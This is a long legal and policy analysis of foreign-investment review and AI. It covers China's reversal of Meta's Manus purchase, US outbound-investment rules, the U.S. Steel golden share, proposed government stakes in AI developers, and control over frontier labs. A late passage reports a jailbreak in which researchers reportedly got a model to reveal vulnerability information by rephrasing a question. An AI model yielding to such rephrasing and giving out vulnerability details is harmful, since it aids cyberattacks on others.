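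China had never publicly used the review mechanism before, according to *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, an analysis by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy. The decision came a few weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing.

### The legal basis for reaching a Singapore company

The Measures cover investment in China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Trivium China suggested two ways Beijing might apply the Measures to the deal. Officials could argue that the original company still had some presence in China. They could also argue that the technology should never have left, so China had never lost jurisdiction.

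The Chambers analysis relies mainly on the law's definition of foreign investment, which includes investment made "indirectly". On this reading, officials treated the Beijing company, the engineers, the software and the Singapore company as one continuous project that had begun in China, and Meta's purchase gave a foreign company control of it. The decision's use of the word "project" fits this explanation, which the analysis presents only as a plausible reconstruction.

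In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, similarly concludes that Chinese regulators look beyond a holding company's location to where its technology, people and data came from.

This explains Beijing's policy, but it fits less well with the text of the Measures, which refer to buying the shares or assets of "enterprises in China". If the Beijing company still owned code or employed engineers, Meta had indirectly bought a Chinese business, and the legal argument is fairly ordinary. Xiao still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025, but that was before the move and doesn't show what remained there in December. If little or nothing remained, Beijing was claiming jurisdiction because of where the software came from, and founders would have no clear way to know when a company had stopped being Chinese.

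The argument about technology exports is also incomplete, because the entry on China's export list that Chambers discusses may not cover Manus's software. That entry covers speech recognition and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, while Zhou describes Manus's core technology as including software that coordinates several AI models. The Commerce Ministry has not publicly found that Manus broke the export rules.

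Trump's 2020 order on TikTok also covered assets abroad, but he could cite ByteDance's purchase of an American business as grounds. The published decision on Manus identifies no comparable business in China.

Trivium China questioned how Beijing could enforce the order when neither Meta nor Manus was in China. Under the Measures, companies that refuse to file or break their conditions face a bad credit record and unspecified penalties, which would hardly worry Meta on their own. But both Manus founders were in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad. These sources of pressure probably mattered more than the penalties.

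### What Meta gave back

At the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). It also told Meta employees to stop using Manus (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). At the time, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to help buy the company back.

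The money came from earlier investors instead. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) listed Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund among the buyers and gave the price as $2 billion. In August, Nikkei Asia reported that Tencent would become the largest shareholder, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026).

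Manus announced its separation from Meta on August 11. It said it would delete data that some users had generated since December 29, 2025, the date of the acquisition. Those users could back up their data on August 23 and restore it two days later, after the deletion, so the aim was probably to clear the copies made under Meta's ownership while letting people keep their work. Manus attributed the deletion to legal requirements in unnamed "specific jurisdictions", according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

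On September 1, Manus announced that it was formally independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it. In October, its parent company raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. The company was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a stock market listing in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a source who said the listing process would not begin before 2027.

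Former Manus employees had worked inside Meta for several months, so Meta's engineers may have learned how the agent was built, and that knowledge is harder to return than shares or user data. In its September statement, Manus mentioned users' data and its leadership, but did not say what had happened to any source code it had shared with Meta. It also did not say where its staff are now based, though China Money Network reports that it plans to hire both in China and abroad.

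Meta recovered roughly what it had paid for Manus, even though Manus's annualised revenue had grown from $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million by June. The investors may therefore have got a bargain, although Meta's advertising systems had helped produce some of that growth.

### Beijing's case and the objections to it

Because officials gave no public reason, the fullest defences of the order come from commentators. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that Beijing was not banning AI companies from going abroad. It said some people considered the order reasonable because selling all of Manus to foreign investors carried significant risk.

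The Chambers article makes a broader argument about protecting Chinese industry. Start-ups can use China's data, engineers and cheap electricity to build a product, then move abroad and sell it to an American technology company. If Beijing allows such sales, the article argues, China will keep losing its most promising AI work just as it becomes valuable. The buyer might even want to eliminate a future competitor.

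Zhou also thinks officials were worried about Chinese data and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation. Concerns about data or controlled technology would be familiar grounds for a security review. The industrial argument is broader. Like the Treasury's case for protecting Qualcomm's research, it treats a company's commercial strength as a matter of national security, so it could justify blocking the sale of almost any successful AI company.

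Trivium China warned that founders who cannot tell which technology transfers China prohibits may become too cautious, move abroad earlier or avoid starting companies in China at all. It also acknowledged that if Beijing let Manus leave and sell itself to Meta, more important companies such as the AI developer DeepSeek could try the same thing.

Investors have a related problem, because venture capital funds make their money by selling their stakes. Zhou writes that they can no longer assume a valuable Chinese technology company will be free to accept a foreign offer. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also warns American venture capital funds and corporate buyers about the consequences. However, some of Manus's early investors bought the company back at roughly the old price, so the order may have cost Meta more than it cost them.

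China's approach gives new founders a reason to leave sooner. Chinese officials have much less basis for intervening in a company that starts in Singapore with engineers already there than in one that develops its product in Beijing and moves later. It is too early to know whether many founders will start their companies abroad.

### Foreign money in Chinese AI companies

China's securities regulator has also been tightening its treatment of "red chip" structures, the offshore arrangements through which foreign investors often buy into Chinese technology companies, according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). In a red chip structure, a company outside mainland China, often in the Cayman Islands, owns the Chinese business. Foreign funds can then buy shares in the offshore parent, which may later list in Hong Kong. The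 tightening makes this common route less dependable for American investors, though it does not ban their investment.

If Manus reorganises as a joint venture incorporated in China, Beijing will have a much simpler case for reviewing the company's next foreign buyer, because the target would clearly be an enterprise in China and officials would no longer need to rely on the history of a "project". Manus's ownership also seems to be becoming more Chinese. Benchmark, which led the 2025 round, is not among the investors AsiaOne names in the October 2026 round.

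### American limits on investing in China

The United States also restricts some of the investments that China reviews. Under an executive order that Biden signed in August 2023, the Treasury set up a programme covering American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. It took effect on January 2, 2025. American investors bring help besides money, and officials did not want that help to strengthen China's military or intelligence services.

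On December 18, 2025, Congress put the programme into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence law. A later president could have revoked Biden's order but cannot repeal a statute. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposed new rules in October. The Treasury is accepting comments until December 7, and the existing rules remain in force in the meantime.

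The proposal would keep the programme's two categories: investments that Americans must notify the Treasury about and investments they may not make. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not normally examine and clear each deal, so investors have to work out for themselves which category applies. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months.

The proposal would retain definitions from the existing regulations where the new statute allows. Those regulations are therefore a useful guide to the AI investments it would prohibit. They generally bar Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops any of the following:

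- an AI system designed exclusively or intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use
- an AI system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations
- an AI system trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^24 operations

Investors must notify the Treasury about companies whose systems fall below these limits but took more than 10^23 operations to train. They must also report investments in AI intended for certain sensitive uses, such as cyber security or controlling robots.

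A limit based on computing power can miss capable models that need relatively little of it to train. A common estimate of the operations used in training multiplies six by the number of active parameters (the adjustable values a model uses for each fragment of text) and by the number of fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is enough to require notification but only a third of the general limit for a prohibition. A company like Manus, which builds agents that use several models, might fall below every computing threshold.

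The existing American rules also exempt some deals in which the buyer acquires the stakes of all of a company's Chinese owners, provided the company no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. Moving to Singapore could therefore help a company's sale to an American buyer qualify for the exemption, even though Beijing disregarded Manus's move there when it ordered Meta to give up the company.

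## Government shares and veto rights as the price of approval

In June 2025, Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, a purchase Biden had prohibited five months earlier. In return, the government received a golden share, which has little or no economic value but gives its holder a veto over specified company decisions. A year later, Trump was also talking about public stakes in AI developers, although there was no foreign purchase for him to approve.

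### A prohibition and its reversal

Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel, a Pittsburgh company founded in 1901, for about $14.9 billion. It had outbid Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival backed by the United Steelworkers union. CFIUS received the companies' notice on March 14, 2024. On the same day, Biden, who was running for re-election, said it was vital for U.S. Steel to stay American-owned. Trump also promised to block the deal.

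The committee could not agree on the risk, and on December 23 it left the decision to Biden. *Biden will decide whether US Steel can be sold* (Boak, Levy and Khalil, 2024) cites an official who said some agencies doubted that a Japanese owner would endanger national security. The companies understood that the departments of Defense, State and the Treasury thought an agreement could deal with any concerns, and that the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, led the opposition.

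Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025, in *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Federal Register, 2025). In *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition*, Biden (2025) called a strong domestically owned steel industry essential to national security and supply chains. His argument resembles the Treasury's about Qualcomm in that the feared harm was the decline of an industry rather than spying or sabotage.

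Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued three days later. In their *Petition for Review* (2025), they argued that Biden had decided the case before the review began, making the process a sham. They said CFIUS staff had admitted that their superiors had not authorised them to discuss the companies' proposed conditions. They also said U.S. Steel sold nothing to the military and could not make plate thick enough for armour or ships.

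Biden's own public statements were strong evidence that he had prejudged the case. The companies had weaker evidence for their further claim that he blocked the deal in exchange for the union's endorsement. The union did endorse him six days after his March statement, but much of the evidence for a bargain came from remarks by executives at Cleveland-Cliffs, who wanted the deal to fail. Like Broadcom, Nippon Steel had not yet completed its purchase, so *Ralls* did little to support its case.

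On April 7, before the court ruled, Trump reopened the case by giving CFIUS 45 days for a new review. He relied on a clause in Biden's order that reserved the president's power to issue further orders. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) write in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, an analysis for the law firm Weil, that no president had previously reopened a case closed by a predecessor. The clause is standard, so any prohibition may now last only as long as later presidents agree with it.

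In the order that the White House published on June 13, Trump kept Biden's prohibition but added an exception that applies if the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to comply with it. He also affirmed Biden's finding that Nippon Steel might threaten national security, and added that the agreement would adequately reduce the threat. Affirming the finding was legally convenient, because the statute gives a president no power to impose conditions on a deal that he finds harmless to national security.

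The purchase closed on June 18. Nippon Steel had promised $11 billion in new investment by 2028, according to Holland & Knight (2025). But its approval is less secure than an ordinary clearance, because a breach could restore the prohibition and Trump again reserved the power to issue further orders.

### The vetoes in U.S. Steel's charter

The government has not published the security agreement, but the vetoes are also in U.S. Steel's corporate charter, which is public. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant article from the June 2025 version. U.S. Steel needs written consent for any of the following:

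| Decision | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | June 18, 2027 |
| Cut employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 |
| Close, idle or sell any other listed production site | June 18, 2035 |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | No date |
| Change the company's name, leave Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | No date |
| Make a material purchase of a competing American business | No date |
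| Let average spot prices over six months fall below 85 percent of a market index | No date |
| Reject the government's recommendations on trade cases | No date |
| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No date |
| Make material changes to how it sources raw materials and steel in the United States | No date |
| Amend the charter, except as the security agreement allows | No date |

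The plant vetoes do not cover temporary idling or closures caused by events outside the company's control. U.S. Steel's summary of the government's rights also lists a veto over moving production or jobs abroad. The charter article does not include that veto, so it may come from the unpublished agreement.

**Who decides.** The charter names Donald J. Trump and requires his consent, or that of someone he designates, while he is president. At any other time, it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the power belongs to "whoever the president is", but under the charter Trump's successor does not personally inherit the veto. This may matter little in practice, since a president can usually replace a Treasury or Commerce secretary who refuses to follow instructions.

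In November 2025, Trump designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce under secretary, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to U.S. Steel's board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). The companies had described Shapiro's seat as one for an independent director. He is independent of Nippon Steel, but he and Kimmitt hold their positions only while they work for the government, unless Trump directs otherwise.

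The June document was the fifth version of the charter, but Trump's letter refers to a sixth, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. So some terms may have changed since June.

### Granite City and the union

The administration used the golden share within three months of the closing. In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. The White House said it blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics (2025). U.S. Steel reversed its decision by September 20.

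A threat was enough, so nobody had to decide whether the plan counted as idling the plant or only as a temporary pause. The case also shows that a veto can work like an order, because if the government bars the company from stopping work at a plant, the company in effect has to keep spending money there.

The effect on workers is less clear. U.S. Steel was negotiating a new contract with the union in the summer of 2026. According to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article, the veto meant the union started the talks with some protection against plant closures and jobs moving overseas, which it would normally have had to bargain for. But the golden share does not stop the company from moving work to nonunion American plants, which was one of the union's main reasons for opposing the deal.

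Labour experts also told Bloomberg Law that U.S. Steel might be more reluctant to promise higher pay when it needs the government's permission to cut investment in a downturn. Workers cannot use the veto themselves, so if a president allows a closure, the union has no right under the charter to prevent it.

### Compared with a mitigation agreement

The companies had offered CFIUS an ordinary mitigation agreement in 2024. They would have kept the headquarters in Pittsburgh, appointed a board with a majority of US citizens, maintained American production and let CFIUS approve directors to monitor compliance. They also promised that Nippon Steel would stay out of U.S. Steel's decisions on trade cases. Many of these terms resemble those Trump later accepted, so the golden share mainly added a different way to enforce such promises.

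If a company breaks an ordinary agreement, the committee can impose a penalty or reopen the case. Under U.S. Steel's charter, a decision made without the required consent has no legal effect. The charter also sets no standard for when the president or his designee should grant or refuse consent, so the government could refuse a closure for reasons unrelated to security, or ask for something in return for allowing it.

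The argument for a permanent veto is reasonable in this case. The companies' late offer, made on December 30, 2024, was limited to 10 years. The law firm Linklaters thought the limit made the offer less valuable because Biden was worried about the long-term survival of American steelmaking. If the danger is that a foreign owner might one day close mills the country needs in a war, the government has reason to want a say over closures for as long as that owner remains.

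This argument does not apply to every veto on the list. A minimum price could in theory stop Nippon Steel from driving other American steelmakers out of business, but it also protects rivals such as Cleveland-Cliffs from competition and keeps prices higher for customers. The limit on pay cuts has even less to do with security. An open-ended share also fits poorly with the administration's policy, announced four months earlier, of seeking fewer open-ended agreements.

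Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it privatised, and France, Italy, Germany and Brazil have had them too. Their use in Europe declined after the European Court of Justice found that several unjustifiably restricted the free movement of capital. The CFIUS lawyer David Plotinsky told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the US government as part of a review.

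Cooley and colleagues point out that nothing prevents CFIUS from demanding a golden share in its own agreements, without the president's involvement. They warn that this could let the committee "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. That overstates the committee's power, because it can make such a demand only when a deal involves a foreign investor, and the companies can abandon the deal. But a seller that badly needs a foreign buyer's money may have little choice but to accept.

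### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

The Trump administration has also taken stakes in companies that were not selling themselves to a foreign buyer. In August 2025, it acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, partly with semiconductor subsidies the government already owed the company. The Defense Department arranged to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which produces rare earth metals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the government holds interests in about 20 private companies (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

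OpenAI first suggested a government stake in itself more than a year before the idea became public, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give Americans a share in the growth from AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the idea to the administration and in Congress.

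On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a much more ambitious plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, and the fund would receive votes, board seats and dividends. Three days later, Trump told reporters that a public stake in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump* reports that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent.

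The *Financial Times* reported on July 2 that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake. At the company's latest valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes. The government could put the shares in Trump accounts or another vehicle that gives households an investment in AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary.

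Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Anthropic had supported a related idea in a paper on capital accounts for the public, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Tom's Hardware reported in July that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join OpenAI's plan.

Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of the fund's value. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, so in its early years the fund would probably have to sell shares or depend on more profitable companies to make the payments.

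David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control. This is a serious objection to Sanders's plan, which would give a public body half the votes, but it applies less directly to a gift of 5 percent.

A small stake creates a different problem, because the government would profit from regulatory decisions that favour the company. In July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. If a release raised OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the public's stake would gain about $4 billion, a small sum for the Treasury. Political pressure could matter more than the money, because officials who delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of shares in millions of household accounts. Requiring equal stakes from every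 developer would remove the reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals, but would give the government a stronger interest in the whole industry's profits.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI developers may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win the administration's favour. Others argue that the government could share the profits more simply by taxing them.

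The legal route is also uncertain. The government obtained its Intel stake under the 2022 law on semiconductor subsidies, and Axios reports that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. OpenAI's proposal does not appear to have led to an agreement by late November 2026. A Korean news article from that time on criticism of Trump's "state capitalism" discusses the government's interests in Intel, MP Materials and U.S. Steel but names no stake in an AI developer (정, 2026, *지분 확보에 경영 개입까지...美서 '트럼프식 국가자본주의' 비판 확산*).

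### Stake, vote and veto

The Cato Institute's count combines ordinary shares, golden shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later), which give a government very different powers.

| Government's position | Share of the company's value | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Yes | When to sell its shares and what to do with the proceeds |
| Stake with votes | Yes | With enough votes, who sits on the board and whether a merger goes ahead |
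| Veto without economic ownership | Little or none | Whether the company may take the steps listed in its charter or contract |

A passive stake in an AI developer would give the government money but no formal say over which models the company trains or releases. The 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be passive if the shares carried no votes. Voting shares of that size would rarely decide anything unless other shareholders were closely divided.

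Sanders's bill would give the fund half the votes, enough to block any proposal that needs a majority of shareholders. The fund would probably also win most contested board elections, since some other investors would not vote or would disagree among themselves. The directors it elected could then replace the chief executive or change the research budget. But a shareholder normally acts through the board, so the fund could not itself order the company to withdraw a model.

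A golden share could cover that decision if the charter listed it. The government might, for example, require its consent before the company sells its most advanced model, moves its headquarters abroad or cuts spending on safety research. The government could block these steps without having a right to any of the profits, but it could not choose the company's managers or make it develop a new product. The share's power would depend almost entirely on which decisions the charter listed.

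If a Japanese ministry held the same vetoes over U.S. Steel that the American government holds, CFIUS would almost certainly conclude that Japan controlled the company, even if the ministry owned no ordinary shares.

A government may also influence a company in which it has none of these rights. According to 정, Trump said in November 2026 that he had played a part in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia needs the government's permission to export advanced chips to China, so its directors have a reason to listen to the president.

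## What the rules would do if a frontier AI developer changed hands

Anthropic raised about $117 billion when it went public in November 2026, but the new shareholders got little say in running the company. Its founders hold most of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Investment review depends largely on who controls a company, so arrangements like these can matter more than the size of an investor's stake.

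### Who controls the developers now

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the offering closed, describes their rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
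| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' single share is enough to win all three. A merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so a buyer would have to persuade the founders and at least some of the trust's directors. A buyer could not replace the board by winning over shareholders, as Broadcom planned to do at Qualcomm.

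Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, but this would hardly affect their control because the Class F share would keep its 50.1 percent. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two situations in which the founders could lose that control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, it follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

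The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors.

Outsiders know less about how anyone could remove the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The trust agreement itself is not public, as the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the later filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. If that is right, a buyer that won over the founders and employees might not need the trustees' support.

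Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, all of it in non-voting Class N shares. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. They included Broadcom, now an American company, which spent about $1 billion, and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

Most of these partners also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A supplier or lender could gain great influence if Anthropic fell behind on its payments. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its contract to pressure the company.

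OpenAI also separates ownership from control of the board. When it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, though it held only about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general for changes in the event that its structure hindered a stock market listing.

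xAI is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded and controls. No similar trust or nonprofit elects its directors, so a change at xAI could come from Musk selling his shares or from SpaceX selling the AI business. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Gulf states as shareholders

MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that also owns 15 percent of the TikTok joint venture, has invested more widely than any other foreign state-linked shareholder. It has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, SpaceX and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC in Anthropic.

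MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. MGX's founding partners are the state investment fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. In 2026, MGX raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund, partly from foreign pension funds. Dina (2026) argues in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that this makes MGX look more like a global asset manager. That may be true of its business, but CFIUS would ask who controls the manager, and a fund's outside investors usually don't control it.

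MGX has not published the size of its Anthropic stake, but it told Bloomberg that its unrealised gain was about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17. The stake is worth more than the gain because MGX paid for its shares, so it must own more than 206 million shares, or about 1.2 percent of the company.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard because its May policy paper argued that democracies must lead in AI without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. This is a fair criticism of the paper, but it doesn't show that Abu Dhabi influences Anthropic's decisions. A small shareholder without special rights would have few ways to influence them.

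MGX could still gain influence by being useful. It has invested in several rounds and owns data centres, which every developer needs. A company that expects to ask an investor for more money has a reason to keep that investor happy, even if no contract requires it. Investment review handles this kind of influence poorly, because CFIUS looks for rights or arrangements that give an investor power over decisions.

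### A 20 percent stake in numbers

If a foreign fund bought 20 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would hold 9.98 percent of the general vote, because all Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent. The fund could not elect any of the three general directors against the founders' wishes, and it would have no vote on the trust's four directors.

Buying a fifth of the Class A shares would cost around $185 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. The known non-voting holdings account for roughly a third of these, leaving about 11 billion Class A shares.

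Buying a fifth of the shares sold in the offering would cost much less and give the buyer much less power. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares, including the underwriters' extra allotment. A fifth of these, about 225 million, would cost $18.7 billion. They would make up only about 2 percent of Class A shares and carry about 1 percent of the general vote, since founders, employees and earlier investors own most of the rest.

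The 9.98 percent figure is just below the 10 percent limit for passive investments under American review rules. A fund that stayed passive and had no special rights would probably be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, if officials measured its votes this way.

The fund could also gain votes without buying more shares. If the founders were deadlocked, their 50.1 percent of the vote would be split in proportion to the Class A vote. The fund would then have 20 percent of the total vote, with 9.98 points from its own shares and 10.02 from its part of the founders' vote. It would also have 20 percent if the founders' voting share disappeared.

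A sale by Amazon would also create new votes, because Class N shares generally convert to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. A foreign company that bought Amazon's whole stake would hold about 18 percent of the enlarged Class A and 9 percent of the general vote.

None of these purchases would give the buyer control of the board. Someone would have to gain power over the founders' company or the trust to get that control, and foreign investment rules would apply to that change only if it could be legally tied to a foreign person.

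**The founders' company.** A foreign investor would control the Class F share if it could direct how the founders' company voted, either as a member or through a private agreement with enough of the founders. The American definition of control covers contracts and informal understandings, so CFIUS could probably review either arrangement, though a private agreement would be harder to find. One foreign member among seven would not normally have control.

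Trustees of Anthropic's trust are appointed and don't buy their seats. If most of them were foreign nationals acting together, or took instructions from a foreign government, officials could argue that a foreign person controlled a majority of Anthropic's board, but they would also need a transaction to review. The statute covers changes in an existing foreign investor's rights and arrangements designed to evade review, and an ordinary appointment fits neither description well. A foreign government that got its preferred trustees appointed one at a time might never make a purchase that CFIUS could undo.

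### Whether model weights are a critical technology

A developer's most valuable asset to a buyer is probably its model weights, the billions of numbers set in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. CFIUS can review a foreign takeover whether or not weights count as a critical technology. That classification mainly affects which smaller deals investors must report, because the export test for mandatory filing applies only to companies with critical technologies.

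In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added certain AI model weights to the export control list, with compliance due that May. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control did not cover models with openly published weights or closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations.

The *AI Diffusion Rule*, written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have made the covered weights a critical technology. This is because it placed their licence requirement among the regional stability controls, which CFIUS includes in its definition of critical technologies in *31 C.F.R. § 800.215* (2020). A foreign investor with an observer seat at a leading developer could then have had to file with CFIUS before buying even a small stake.

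The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the bureau also told its officials not to enforce it. Commentators have since treated the control on weights as gone, but an instruction not to enforce a rule is weaker than a formal repeal. The CFIUS test depends on whether an export would need a licence, not on whether the requirement is enforced, so a careful investor would want to see the formal repeal.

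#### The June 2026 restriction

Little more than a year later, the government imposed a much broader restriction on one company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

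The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the result to the White House (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them too.

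Amazon had no vote at Anthropic, but if these reports are right, information from Amazon led the government to shut down Anthropic's main product. Amazon also sells rival models, so it may have had commercial reasons to report the flaw as well as security ones. A shareholder's voting rights would not reveal this kind of influence.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The department can send one privately and without the usual public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never for an order this broad. The two models had not been under any export restriction before.

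The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable sees only the reply, not the weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

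The best counterargument is that users can sometimes copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard article replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version they run, yet the rules do not treat releasing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit export law better because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mostly restrict foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem that worried the government.

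The letter cited the provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act. Controls under that provision can trigger a mandatory CFIUS filing, as Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* explains. While the letter was in force, a foreign investor negotiating for technical information or a board seat could reasonably have worried that it had to file.

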